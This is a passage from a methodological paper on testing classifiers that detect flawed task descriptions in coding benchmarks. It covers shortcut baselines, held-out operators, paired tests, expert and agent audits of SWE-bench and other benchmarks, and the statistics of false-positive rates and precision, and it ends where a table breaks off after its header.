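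| Dataset | F1, best model | F1, word counts only |
|---|---:|---:|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 |

A high score on BigVul or Devign is thus weak evidence that a model understands security flaws. The highest score in the table is on one of the datasets that can be nearly solved using word counts.

When a baseline that relies on a shortcut scores well, the classifier may be using the same shortcut. Researchers can check by testing the classifier on items where the shortcut fails. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested pairs of functions from before and after a security fix. Fixes tend to add code, so the rule "the shorter function is vulnerable" is right for about nine pairs in ten. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models. On pairs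 of nearly equal length, where the length rule is no better than guessing, these classifiers still picked the vulnerable function 78% of the time. But on pairs where the fix had removed code, they were right only 55% of the time, so they had mostly learned to recognise the code that fixes add.

Constraint removal has a similar bias, because the flawed version is usually shorter. A baseline that scores items one at a time could miss this, since a LiveCodeBench problem that has lost a sentence is still far longer than most MBPP problems. The length rule should therefore also be tested within pairs of original and flawed versions. The source benchmark barely predicts the label in SpecValidator's data, because each benchmark supplies nearly equal numbers of all four labels. The source matters when the flawed and sound items come from different collections.

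If the classifier clearly beats these baselines, it has learned something beyond the listed features, but that could still be a shortcut nobody thought to list.

### Hold out an operator, a writer and a benchmark

An ordinary test set contains the same kinds of alteration as the training data. A harder test leaves one kind out of training and then measures how well the classifier detects it.

*Automatic Microprocessor Performance Bug Detection* (Carvajal Barboza, Jacob and colleagues, 2020) provides a protocol for testing whether a detector finds types of injected flaw that were absent from its training data. The researchers injected 14 types of bug, with several variants of each, into simulated processor designs. These bugs make a processor slower without making its results wrong. For every test, they excluded from the training data all variants of the tested bug type and also the tested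 design. Their best detector found 84% of the bugs overall, and 91.5% of those that slowed the processor by at least 1%. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only four bug-free designs.

The detector's method may explain part of this success. Its first stage learns from bug-free designs to predict a processor's speed from counts of its internal events. Its second stage flags a design when those predictions are far off, whatever the cause. However, a simpler classifier trained directly on labelled bugs also found 75% of the unfamiliar ones without false alarms, so ordinary classifiers can also succeed under this protocol.

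Carvajal Barboza and colleagues also tested what happens when the supposedly bug-free training designs contain a minor bug. With one such bug, detection fell from 84% to 69% and the false-positive rate rose to 15%. With another, detection fell to 74% and the false-positive rate rose to 20%. A classifier of task descriptions could get worse in a similar way if the training descriptions presumed clean contain natural flaws.

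SpecValidator's three main alterations are too different for this check. If a classifier is trained only on typing errors and vague synonyms, it is unsurprising if it fails to detect an omission. Constraint removal offers a better set of operators, because the instructions of Akli and colleagues cover seven kinds of content: numeric bounds, ordering rules, conditions on the input, edge cases, formulas, error handling and output format. Researchers could train on six kinds and test on the seventh, then repeat for each kind. If recall for missing ordering rules falls sharply when the training data leaves them out, the classifier has probably learned to look for familiar phrases.

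A classifier's score on an operator left out of training should be compared with its score on the same operator when training includes it, because some flaws are harder to find than others. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) injected 11 kinds of defect into diagrams of a system's main concepts, then asked language models to compare the diagrams with a written description of the system. The models found 98% of the attributes added from an unrelated field, but only 62% of the missing attributes. The models had not been trained on any of these kinds of defect, so the difference cannot be a failure to generalise from training.

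A second language model can apply the same operators to the same test items, using the instructions that Akli and colleagues published. If recall falls, and a human check finds the second model's alterations equally good, the classifier had probably learned GPT-5-mini's habits. A script that only deletes the words would avoid introducing any model's habits.

The final step is to train on two benchmarks and test on the third. The result is clearer when the third is HumanEval or MBPP than when it is LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench supplies nearly half of SpecValidator's data, so leaving it out also makes the training set much smaller. A second classifier trained on an equally small random sample would show how much of any drop comes from the smaller training set. LiveCodeBench's worked samples also often restore a deleted constraint, so low recall there may reflect wrong labels.

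Holding out flaw authors, flaw forms or benchmarks one at a time helps to locate a weakness. Holding out all three together is closer to actual use, where the authors and forms are unfamiliar and the benchmark is often new. Good scores would show that the classifier generalises across the alterations researchers thought of.

### Paired tests

A paired test scores the same item before and after one small change. Everything else stays the same, so the change must cause any difference in score. The HumanEval problem `incr_list`, without its worked examples, gives a set of four versions:

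| Version | Text | Flaw score should be |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Return list with elements incremented by 1. | low |
| Flawed | Return list with elements incremented by a number. | high |
| Flawed, with padding | Return list with elements incremented by a number. The list can have any length. | high |
| Repaired | Return list with elements incremented by a number. That number is always 1. | low |

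The repair supplies the missing information in new words, since restoring the original text would only repeat the first comparison. A classifier that reacts to signs of rewriting would still flag the repaired version. One that treats short texts as flawed would give the padded version a lower flaw score, even though the padding doesn't supply the missing information.

The simplest result to report is the share of pairs in which the flawed version scores higher than the original, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. The measure still works if some originals have natural flaws, because the version with an additional flaw should still score higher. Pairs in which the alteration did no harm make the result unreliable, so somebody should read the pairs and remove those.

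A classifier can rank a pair correctly and still give both versions the same label, if both scores fall on the same side of its threshold. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore sort the pairs by their two labels. The classifier can be correct on both, flag both, clear both, or get the pair backwards. If it ignored the text and flagged every item with probability p, the expected shares would be

- both flagged: p²
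- both cleared: (1 − p)²
- correct: p(1 − p)
- reversed: p(1 − p).

The net score is the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed pairs. It is zero for such a classifier for any p, and it equals recall minus the false-positive rate on the same pairs.

F1 can hide these differences. On 1,000 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 both had an F1 of 0.67. GPT-5.2 flagged both functions in 82% of pairs and classified both correctly in 11%, while Grok 4.3 flagged both in 53% and classified both correctly in 25%. Across 42 model-benchmark combinations, F1 rose with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both functions (rank correlation 0.86) but was nearly unrelated to the share it classified correctly (0.16).

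The six detectors that Risse and Böhme tested had an average accuracy of 65.7% on an ordinary test set, but 43.4% on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. Accuracy below 50% means that the detectors labelled both functions wrongly in more pairs than they labelled both correctly. Training on pairs raised average accuracy on them to 59.8%. SpecValidator's training data already includes both the flawed and unflawed versions of most items, so a poor result on pairs would be harder to attribute to a lack of paired training.

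A good result shows that the classifier responds to the loss of information from the text, but many natural flaws involve no such loss.

### A worked example

The table below uses invented numbers for a classifier tested on 200 flawed and 200 sound items. F1 is averaged over the two labels, so random guessing scores about 0.50. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the last column gives the score of a small classifier given only each item's length and format.

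| Test | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | F1, length and format only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random split | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Split by source item | 74% | 22% | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Sound items harmlessly rewritten | 74% | 36% | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| One operator held out | 60% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Second writing model | 50% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| One benchmark held out | 48% | 38% | 0.55 | 0.52 |

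With a random split, the classifier looks useful and scores well above the shallow baseline. Splitting by source item lowers its score by 0.04, mostly through lower recall, which suggests that it had recognised some flawed items by comparison with training items derived from the same source.

The third row uses the same flawed items as before, so recall is unchanged. The classifier now flags 14 more of every 100 sound items, only because a language model has rewritten them. Holding out an operator barely changes the false-positive rate, but the classifier misses many more of the flaws that operator injects.

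When a second model writes both the flawed and the harmless versions, recall falls by 10 points and the false-positive rate also falls. The classifier probably based some of its earlier flags, both correct and incorrect, on the first model's style. F1 drops by only 0.02, less than its standard error of about 0.025, so readers who saw only F1 would miss the loss of recall.

When the benchmark is also unfamiliar, the classifier flags 48% of flawed items and 38% of sound ones, a net score of 0.10. It could, for example, be flagging only the flawed version in 15% of pairs, only the sound version in 5%, both in 33% and neither in 47%. It would then give the same answer to both versions in 80% of pairs. Its F1 is only 0.03 above the shallow baseline's, a difference that could be due to chance.

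The size of each step depends on the order of the rows, but the total fall from 0.80 to 0.55 does not. If the benchmark had changed first, that step might have been larger and the later ones smaller.

### Why these checks can only refute transfer

A result like the one in the last row is strong evidence against general transfer to natural flaws. Natural flaws differ from the training data in every way tested in the table and probably in others, so a classifier that performs close to chance here is unlikely to find most of them. It could still find the few that resemble its training examples.

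Passing all five checks does not show that a classifier detects natural flaws, because every test item was made by altering a description. The classifier could still miss every flaw that arose because an author overlooked a case.

Two models can score almost the same on injected defects and still differ widely in precision, the share of reported problems that human reviewers accept, on unaltered diagrams. In a study by Delcourt and colleagues, GPT-5-mini found 86.6% of the injected defects and GPT-5.3-Codex found 87.1%. On unaltered diagrams, their precision was 35.5% and 63.7%, respectively. Across six combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between the injected-defect score and precision on unaltered diagrams was 0.62, which could easily be chance with only six points.

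## Collecting natural flaws with labels that can be trusted

A direct test of transfer needs unaltered benchmark items that someone has checked and labelled flawed or sound. The labels can come from expert reviewers, AI agents that audit benchmarks, or records of people who had trouble following a description. These sources all tend to over-represent flaws that are easy to notice, so a classifier can score better on their labels than it would on a complete list of a benchmark's flaws.

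### Ratings from expert reviewers

In 2024, OpenAI screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks by having three developers rate each one, mainly on whether its description is underspecified and whether its tests reject valid solutions. Ratings run from 0 to 3, where 0 means no problem, 1 means a minor one, and 2 or 3 means the task is unfit for use. Every developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. The ratings and the rubric are public, so researchers can already test a classifier on them.

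OpenAI kept the most severe of the three reviewers' ratings for each task. By that rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified description and 61.1% had unfair tests, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% for these or other problems. It acknowledges that the rule removes some sound tasks. If each reviewer wrongly flagged 10% of sound descriptions, independently of the others, at least one of the three would flag 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of them. Discarding those tasks may be acceptable when building a clean benchmark, but the labels are poorly suited to scoring a classifier, because they would count some of its correct judgments as errors.

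*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) uses the same ratings more strictly. It keeps only the descriptions on which the reviewers agreed, minus 34 that two of its authors removed after a recheck. This left 61 underspecified descriptions and 1,015 well-specified ones. Under OpenAI's rule, about 650 of the 1,699 descriptions count as underspecified, so roughly nine out of ten of those labels depended on a disagreement or failed the recheck. But the strict set is also biased, because it excludes descriptions where only one reviewer noticed a missing requirement, and those flaws are probably also the hardest for a classifier to detect. Researchers who use these ratings should report results under both rules.

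The two questions also overlap. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, but OpenAI discarded only 68.3% of tasks, so at least 31.1% had both problems. At least four in five tasks with an underspecified description therefore also had unfair tests. This is unsurprising, because when the tests demand a detail that the description omits, a reviewer can blame either one. At least another 22.8% of tasks had unfair tests but a description that the reviewers accepted. These tasks need to be counted separately when a classifier reads only descriptions.

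A second set of expert labels covers more programming languages. For *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), two annotators independently reviewed each of 2,456 tasks and then agreed on one final label. A separate team checked samples against its own reference answers and required at least 80% accuracy, which allows up to one wrong label in five.

Models have done poorly on OpenAI's ratings so far. *SWE-rebench* (2025), which describes an automated way to collect coding tasks, fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on these ratings. On the 84 validation descriptions with high severity ratings, the model had a precision of 47% and a recall of 20%, down from 51% and 26% before fine-tuning. Training on natural labels therefore doesn't guarantee success, at least when the labels are this noisy.

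Its successor, *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), tested prompted models on all 1,699 tasks:

| Prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original, description only | 75% | 24% |
| Revised | 66% | 40% |
| With the reference solution and tests added | 83% | 10% |

Extra evidence made the flags more reliable, but the model missed 90% of the descriptions that reviewers had flagged. It may have missed them because the solution made the intended reading look obvious. Tu and colleagues suspect the same effect in benchmark authors. Human reviewers could make the same mistake if they read the solution first.

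### Audits of benchmarks that people had already screened

SWE-bench Verified contains only tasks that all three reviewers rated 0 or 1 on both questions. Even so, OpenAI's February 2026 audit found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it covered. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A second team verified every issue that the audit's first reviewers raised. A "sound" label from three experienced developers is therefore weak evidence that an item has no flaw.

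OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and nobody audited the other 362. The 16.4% is therefore a lower limit for the whole benchmark, while the 59.4% is probably well above the overall rate. Choosing problems that a model fails also favours flaws that make solvers fail. It tends to miss underspecified descriptions where most solvers happen to guess what the author wanted.

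Of the 82 flawed problems, 49 had tests that enforced specific implementation details and 26 had tests for functions the description did not mention. These problems are therefore better suited to a classifier that reads both the description and the tests than to one that reads only the description.

The July 2026 audit covered the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents ran tests and read the surrounding code, which often settles an apparent ambiguity. After several independent runs per task, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision, labelling 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and labelled 249 broken (34.1%).

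Both reviews started from the same 286 tasks, so the number that both called broken is at least 200 + 249 − 286 = 163 and at most 200. OpenAI does not give the exact number, but it may well be close to 200, because "not broken" was never the most common human label on a flagged task. The 74% overlap that OpenAI reports is between the categories of flaw that the two reviews chose.

Weak tests explain much of the difference between the two totals. The engineers chose them as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark; in the agent review, the figure was 4.1%. Without those tasks, the totals are about 24.7% and 23.3%. The calculation is rough, because a task can have several faults, but it suggests the two reviews agreed fairly well on how common specification flaws are. An answer key for a specification classifier should leave out tasks whose only fault is weak tests.

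The engineers first judged each task from its description, tests and reference solution. They then saw the filter's analysis, assigned a label and a severity, and sent disagreements for further review. Forming an opinion first limits the influence of the analysis, but the analysis could still influence the final label. The engineers also saw only flagged tasks, which could lead them to expect a flaw in each one. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the audit provides no labels for them.

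### Agents that audit benchmarks

An AI agent can compare a description with its tests and solution for much less than an engineer would cost. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) present a system called Auto Benchmark Audit in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. One agent downloads a benchmark and lists where to find each task's instruction, tests, reference solution and environment. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, opens those files and looks for conflicts. For each problem, it records a category (instruction, environment or evaluation), a severity, the supporting evidence and a suggested fix.

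The severity depends on how five competent developers would do if they received only the instruction. If most of them could reliably write a solution that passes, the severity is 0, even if the task is very hard. It is 1 if they could find the expected approach with deliberate work, and 2 if no amount of expertise would make up for what is missing or misleading.

The agent reported at least one issue of severity 2, which Wang and colleagues call major, in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. These figures are not corrected for false alarms or missed flaws, and they include broken environments and wrong reference answers as well as specification flaws.

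To measure precision, human reviewers read a sample of the reported issues:

| Issues reviewed | Number | Reviewer agreed | Agreed at least partly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Major, from 12 benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor, from 12 benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major, from SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 92% | 96% |

For the last row, the agent had also read solvers' attempts at the tasks. The reviewers judged claims that came with evidence and an explanation, so they may have accepted some that were persuasive but wrong.

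Recall is harder to measure because it requires a list of flaws compiled without the agent's help. Wang and colleagues used a set of repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had proposed independently. The agent had found 14 of the 21 issues that the repairs addressed (66.7%), or 17 if partial matches count. These figures measure recall only on flaws that the maintainers had noticed.

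Again, the agent had read solvers' attempts. When it had only the task files, it reported major issues in 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 85 of the 731 in SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's reviewers found at least 82 flawed tasks in Verified and 200 to 249 in Pro. Even if OpenAI's list included every task in which the agent reported a major issue, the agent found at most 26% of the flawed tasks in Verified and 43% of those in Pro. It reported minor issues in another 36 tasks in Verified and 142 in Pro, so part of the gap may come from a stricter definition of "major".

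Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, which needs only one call to a language model per task. It gives the model the task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment, and instructs it to check each in turn and then merge duplicate findings. Tu and colleagues tested five models on 50 bioinformatics tasks from BixBench. Experts had independently revised 17 of these tasks, fixing 24 issues. The best single model identified 13 of the 24 exactly (54.2%), and the five together identified 20 (83.3%). The total falls to 11 if we count only issues that at least three models identified.

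Together, the five models reported 383 findings, including duplicates, and 272 of them did not match any expert revision. Tu and colleagues sorted these by hand:

| Type of unmatched finding | Number |
|---|---:|
| Complaint about grading, with no demonstrated harm | 112 |
| Dispute about a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for information that the environment supplies | 44 |
| Valid clarification that does not affect the score | 44 |
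| Strong evidence of a contradiction that changes the answer | 24 |

The last 24 findings describe only five distinct problems. Most unmatched findings were therefore of little use, but the five problems show that the experts' list was incomplete. The experts also made an unnecessary correction, requiring one answer to be reported as a decimal although the grader already accepted percentages. An answer key based on their revisions would wrongly label the original question as flawed.

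Tu and colleagues also report that BenchGuard's best model recovered 10 of 12 confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench. This is weaker evidence of recall because BenchGuard's own audits had found those defects before the benchmark's authors confirmed them.

Findings from these agents are useful as candidate labels, but a person has to confirm them. Without that check, a classifier would score well for agreeing with the agent, even where the agent was wrong. A set of only confirmed findings would still omit any flaws the agent missed.

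The agents are also the baseline that a trained classifier has to beat. An audit by Wang and colleagues' system costs about $0.60 per task, while BenchGuard costs about $0.29 with all five models and about one cent with the cheapest. A small classifier such as SpecValidator costs even less, but the saving hardly matters for a benchmark of 500 tasks, though it could for someone filtering millions of training problems. A fair comparison would run the agent twice on the same human-labelled items, once with all the files and once with only the description. The second run would show whether training on injected flaws adds anything to what a prompted model can do with the same text.

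### Flaws that left a written record

Some natural flaws come with evidence because they caused somebody trouble. Ma and colleagues collected the real gaps in *IdeaAmbig* from GitHub questions about published machine-learning methods and from reports by researchers who tried to reproduce such methods. An answer from the method's authors, or the original code, shows what they intended. Each flawed description therefore has a repaired counterpart, which makes paired tests possible with natural flaws.

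Ma and colleagues collected 4,106 closed or answered GitHub issues from 50 prominent repositories, and a first filter left 800. Of these, 152 contained a gap with a documented resolution, and 121 ended up in the benchmark. From 396 reproducibility reports, they kept 42 gaps. To appear in the set, a gap had to affect a method that people cared to implement, and somebody had to notice it, write about it and get an answer. The set therefore misses any gap that every reader silently filled with the same wrong guess.

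Ma and colleagues also split descriptions with several gaps into items with one gap each, and rebuilt the descriptions from papers and repositories. The flaws are natural, but the texts are not exactly what the original readers saw, so a classifier could respond to the style of the rebuilt text, just as it could respond to the style of injected flaws.

Expert reviews of software proposals leave a fuller record. *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark earlier called SpecBench, collects 58 proposals for changes to projects such as Linux, Python and Kubernetes. The discussions averaged 94 comments from 15 reviewers. The benchmark's 1,726 criteria come from these discussions, and each is a deficiency that the experts found or a revision that they agreed on. Of these criteria, 35.6% were satisfied by none of the 23 AI agents tested, so the record includes many flaws that current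 models miss.

Only some of these deficiencies are specification flaws. One Kubernetes proposal lets an application divide its processes into groups but doesn't specify whether one group may start when another cannot, so the required behaviour is undetermined. Reviewers also objected that the proposal let applications set their own waiting times, which conflicts with the project's principle that administrators control shared resources. The second objection is to a bad design that the text describes clearly, so a specification classifier should not have to flag it.

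A finding that is absent from the expert record may still be correct, since even 15 reviewers can overlook a flaw. Hamblin and colleagues therefore neither credit nor penalize such a finding unless it contradicts the experts. This is fair to the agents, but it means the benchmark cannot measure precision.

Differences between independent programs are another kind of record. If two teams implement the same document and their programs behave differently, the document may be ambiguous. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* compared two implementations to check 197 ambiguities that a language model had proposed. The comparison confirmed 40, and experts checked the other 157 against the text. The study gives no recall, because nobody has a complete list of the cases that the documents fail to cover. Comparing implementations also misses gaps that both teams filled in the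 same way.

### A protocol for labelling

Since each existing source leaves out some flaws, the most useful labels come from reviewing a sample of the benchmark on which the classifier will run. The procedure could be:

1. Draw items at random from those the classifier flagged and from those it passed, then shuffle them together. Reviewers do not see the classifier's output or learn how many items it flagged.
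2. Each reviewer reads what a solver would receive and writes down every reasonable reading of the task.
3. The reviewer then opens the tests and reference solution, and records whether they accept each reading.
4. A second reviewer does the same without seeing the first reviewer's notes.
5. A third person settles disagreements, and the published data includes the original labels.

Labelers should have a written criterion for a flaw before they start. Ma and colleagues call a description unready if two competent implementers could make materially different choices with no evidence for which one the author intended. Wang and colleagues use a similar test, but accept a vague instruction if any expert would know the standard approach. A description can also be flawed when solvers agree on what it means. In the ScienceAgentBench task that asks for drugs in SMILES notation, competent solvers would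 all follow the instruction, and all would fail. The criterion should therefore also count an item as flawed if an answer that correctly follows the description fails the tests.

Steps 2 and 3 separate the flaws that a reader can see in the description from those that appear only in comparison with the tests:

| Do reasonable readings differ? | Do the tests accept all of them? | Label |
|---|---|---|
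| No | Yes | Sound |
| Yes | Yes | Vague, but harmless to the grading |
| Yes | No | Flaw visible in the description |
| No | No | Flaw visible only in comparison with the tests |

Recall for a classifier that reads only descriptions should be reported separately for the last two rows. The order of the steps matters because a reviewer who has seen the solution may no longer notice that the description allowed anything else.

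The agreement between reviewers needs care when flaws are rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 2 of 100 items, but not the same ones. They agree on 96 items, yet they have not agreed on a single flaw. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Reviewers who each flag 2% of items at random would agree on 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.08% of them. If the observed agreement is 96%, κ = (0.96 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ −0.02, which is no better than chance. Kappa can also be misleadingly low when almost every item gets the same label. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), two annotators marked which kinds of information appeared in the 500 bug reports of SWE-bench Verified. For 96.6% of the reports, they agreed on whether a summary was present, but kappa was close to zero because nearly every report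 has one. Researchers should therefore publish both raw agreement and kappa, along with the number of items that both reviewers flagged.

They should also measure agreement before discarding difficult items. Ma and colleagues report a kappa of 0.84 for whether a description with a real gap was ready to implement, but two rounds of review had already removed unclear cases. Reviewers would probably agree less often on a random sample from a benchmark.

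### Why solver failure is weak evidence

Running solvers is much cheaper than paying reviewers, but a solver's failure is an unreliable sign of a flaw because solvers also fail sound tasks that are hard and sometimes pass flawed ones. Akli and colleagues treated failure as a sign of a flaw with SpecValidator's flags.

Flawed tasks can be harder or easier, on average, than well-specified ones. Among the Python tasks in the test set of *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, the reference solutions for underspecified tasks average 74.4 lines, compared with 26.1 for well-specified ones. Solvers would probably fail more of the underspecified tasks even if someone repaired every description. In the paper's multilingual set, the underspecified tasks have shorter solutions, averaging 98.0 lines compared with 139.5 for the others. The greater difficulty of the well-specified tasks there could hide the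 effect of real flaws.

Memorised answers can hide flaws too, because they let a solver pass flawed tasks that it would otherwise fail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of certain tasks or their solutions that it had not given them.

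Wang and colleagues' agent had access to the solvers' attempts, so they checked whether it was only flagging tasks that solvers had failed. On most of the benchmarks, a substantial share of its flags were on tasks that the solver had passed. They also found that removing flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%. Solvers therefore do worse on the flagged tasks, but this result doesn't show whether the reason is flaws or difficulty.

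An invented example shows how large the effect of difficulty can be. A classifier flags 100 items that are mostly hard and passes 900 that are mostly easy. None of the items has a flaw, and the solver does equally well on flagged and unflagged items of the same difficulty:

| Items | Pass rate, easy | Pass rate, hard | Pass rate, all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged (20 easy, 80 hard) | 80% | 30% | 40% |
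| Unflagged (630 easy, 270 hard) | 80% | 30% | 65% |

The solver scores 25 points lower on the flagged items, although every flag is a false alarm. The useful comparison is therefore between flagged and unflagged items of matched difficulty, from the same benchmark and of similar age, so that solvers are about equally likely to have memorised both. In this example, matching would reduce the gap to zero.

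Pass rates are a poor measure of difficulty for this purpose because flaws also lower them. SWE-bench's public ratings are better, since reviewers estimated how long a developer would need for each task assuming it had no flaws. For benchmarks without such estimates, the size of the reference solution is a rougher alternative.

If flagged items still do worse after matching, the flagged group probably contains more flaws, but the result does not show which items have them. Repairing the descriptions gives more direct evidence. Researchers can add the missing requirement to each flagged description, add a harmless sentence of similar length to each matched unflagged one, and run the solvers again. Ma and colleagues ran a small experiment like this, without the harmless additions. They supplied the missing detail for 20 injected gaps, and the share of programs that passed all tests rose from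 45% to 85%. Someone must still check each repair, because a sentence that reveals part of the solution would also help solvers with a hard task that had no flaw.

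## What a false-positive rate on clean data shows and does not show

The share of "clean" descriptions that a classifier flags is often the first figure researchers can report, because it requires no labelled natural flaws. This share is the false-positive rate if reviewers have verified that the descriptions are sound; otherwise, it mixes false alarms with correct flags.

### The number of false alarms to expect

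Suppose reviewers have verified a random sample of 500 sound descriptions from a benchmark, and a classifier flags 20 of them. Its false-positive rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2.6% to 6.1%. If it then runs on 1,000 new items from the same benchmark, researchers can expect about 40 false alarms if all of the items are sound, and fewer if some are flawed.

Together with the number of flags, this limit also gives a minimum for precision. If the classifier flags 150 of the 1,000 items and at most 40 flags are false alarms, at least 110 are correct, so precision is at least 73%. In general, if f is the false-positive rate and q is the share of all items that the classifier flags,

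precision ≥ 1 − f/q.

If f is 6.1%, the top of its interval, the minimum falls to 59%. If the classifier flags only 45 of the 1,000 items, the minimum is 11% even when f is 4%. The formula is therefore useful only when the classifier flags many more items than false alarms alone could explain.

The verified items have to come from the benchmark the classifier will run on. Medicine has the same rule for specificity, which is 1 − f. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, advises in its guidance on diagnostic studies that the term applies only to people from the intended population who don't have the condition. If doctors will use a test on hospital patients, its results on healthy volunteers belong in a separate table.

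### Why a low rate does not imply high recall

A classifier that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of 0%. He et al. ended up with such a classifier when they trained it to detect variable misuse using only real bugs. Their two-phase classifier wrongly flagged 25 of 61,539 correct functions, a rate of 0.04%, but it missed 86% of the bugs.

A low false-positive rate means little without the recall to compare it with. A classifier that flags 5% of sound items and 5% of flawed ones does no better than flagging 5% of all items at random.

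SpecValidator flagged none of 40 HumanEval descriptions. Either those descriptions have no natural flaws or SpecValidator missed the ones they have. Nobody reviewed the 40 descriptions, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

### What zero flags in a small sample can rule out

Even if all 40 HumanEval descriptions are sound, the true false-positive rate could be well above zero. If each sound item has the same probability f of a false alarm, independently of the others, the probability of no false alarms in n items is (1 − f)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of f at which this probability falls to 5%:

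(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 40, the limit is 7.2%. A classifier with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of flagging nothing.

Taking logarithms of both sides of the equation gives n ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who report an operation with no complications so far.

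| Sound items, none flagged | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Researchers need about 300 verified sound items, none of them flagged, to support a claim that the false-positive rate is below 1%. HumanEval has only 164 items. SpecValidator's training set included the original versions of most of them, labeled "clean", so running SpecValidator on the rest of HumanEval would not be a fair test.

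The usual formula for an error bar fails here. It puts the interval at f ± 1.96 √[f(1 − f)/n], which has zero width when the observed rate is 0. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval, which stays valid near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval. For 0 flags in 40, the two-sided Wilson interval runs from 0% to 8.8%. (It is wider than the 7.2% limit because it allows for errors in both directions.)

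These limits assume independent items. If 40 descriptions come from four authors, ten each, a classifier that mistakes one author's style for a flaw may flag all ten of that author's descriptions, and the sample is closer to four observations than to 40. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual intervals are also too narrow for small sets of related questions, even with a standard correction for the grouping.

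When flaws are rare, a small uncertainty in the false-positive rate can make precision very uncertain. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a screening test for a genetic disorder that affects about one newborn in 250,000. The first 13,000 babies all tested negative, and then one tested positive. The probability that this baby has the disorder is 100% if the test never gives a false positive, but 1.7% if the false-positive rate is at its upper limit of 3/13,000.

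To get a single estimate, Smith and colleagues combined the results with an initial guess equivalent to one false alarm in 1,000 tests. Adding 13,000 tests with no false alarms gives one in 14,000, which puts the probability that the baby was ill at 5.3%. Further tests showed that the baby was healthy. The same method works for a classifier, but with 40 items the answer depends heavily on the initial guess. A guess of one false alarm in 20 gives 1/60, or 1.7%, and a guess of two in 20 gives 3.3%.

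### How the same false-positive rate gives different precision

Precision depends on recall r and prevalence p as well as on f. Correct flags make up a share pr of all items, and false alarms a share (1 − p)f. Dividing the first share by the second gives

odds that a flag is correct = [p / (1 − p)] × (r / f).

The odds that a flagged item is flawed equal the odds that any given item is flawed multiplied by r/f, where r is the classifier's recall and f is its false-positive rate. Halving f improves the odds as much as doubling r, but there is usually more room to reduce f. For example, a classifier with 60% recall can't double its recall, but its false-positive rate might fall from 5% to 0.5%.

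Two of the detectors that He and colleagues trained on injected bugs show how much the first factor matters. The variable-misuse detector had a precision of 3.4% and a false-positive rate of about 5.4%. The wrong-operator detector found 241 of 491 bugs with a precision of 9.69%, so it must have flagged about 241 / 0.0969 = 2,487 functions. About 2,246 of those were false alarms. There were 41,303 bug-free functions, so its false-positive rate was also about 5.4%.

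The two detectors have the same false-positive rate, but the wrong-operator detector is nearly three times as precise. Most of the difference is because wrong-operator bugs were about twice as common in the test data, and the rest is because that detector has higher recall. At its current recall, the variable-misuse detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.19% for half of its flags to be correct.

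The next table gives precision for a classifier with 60% recall. With a 5% false-positive rate, precision is low when 2% of items are flawed and high when 40% are.

| Prevalence | Precision at f = 1% | Precision at f = 5% | Precision at f = 15% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
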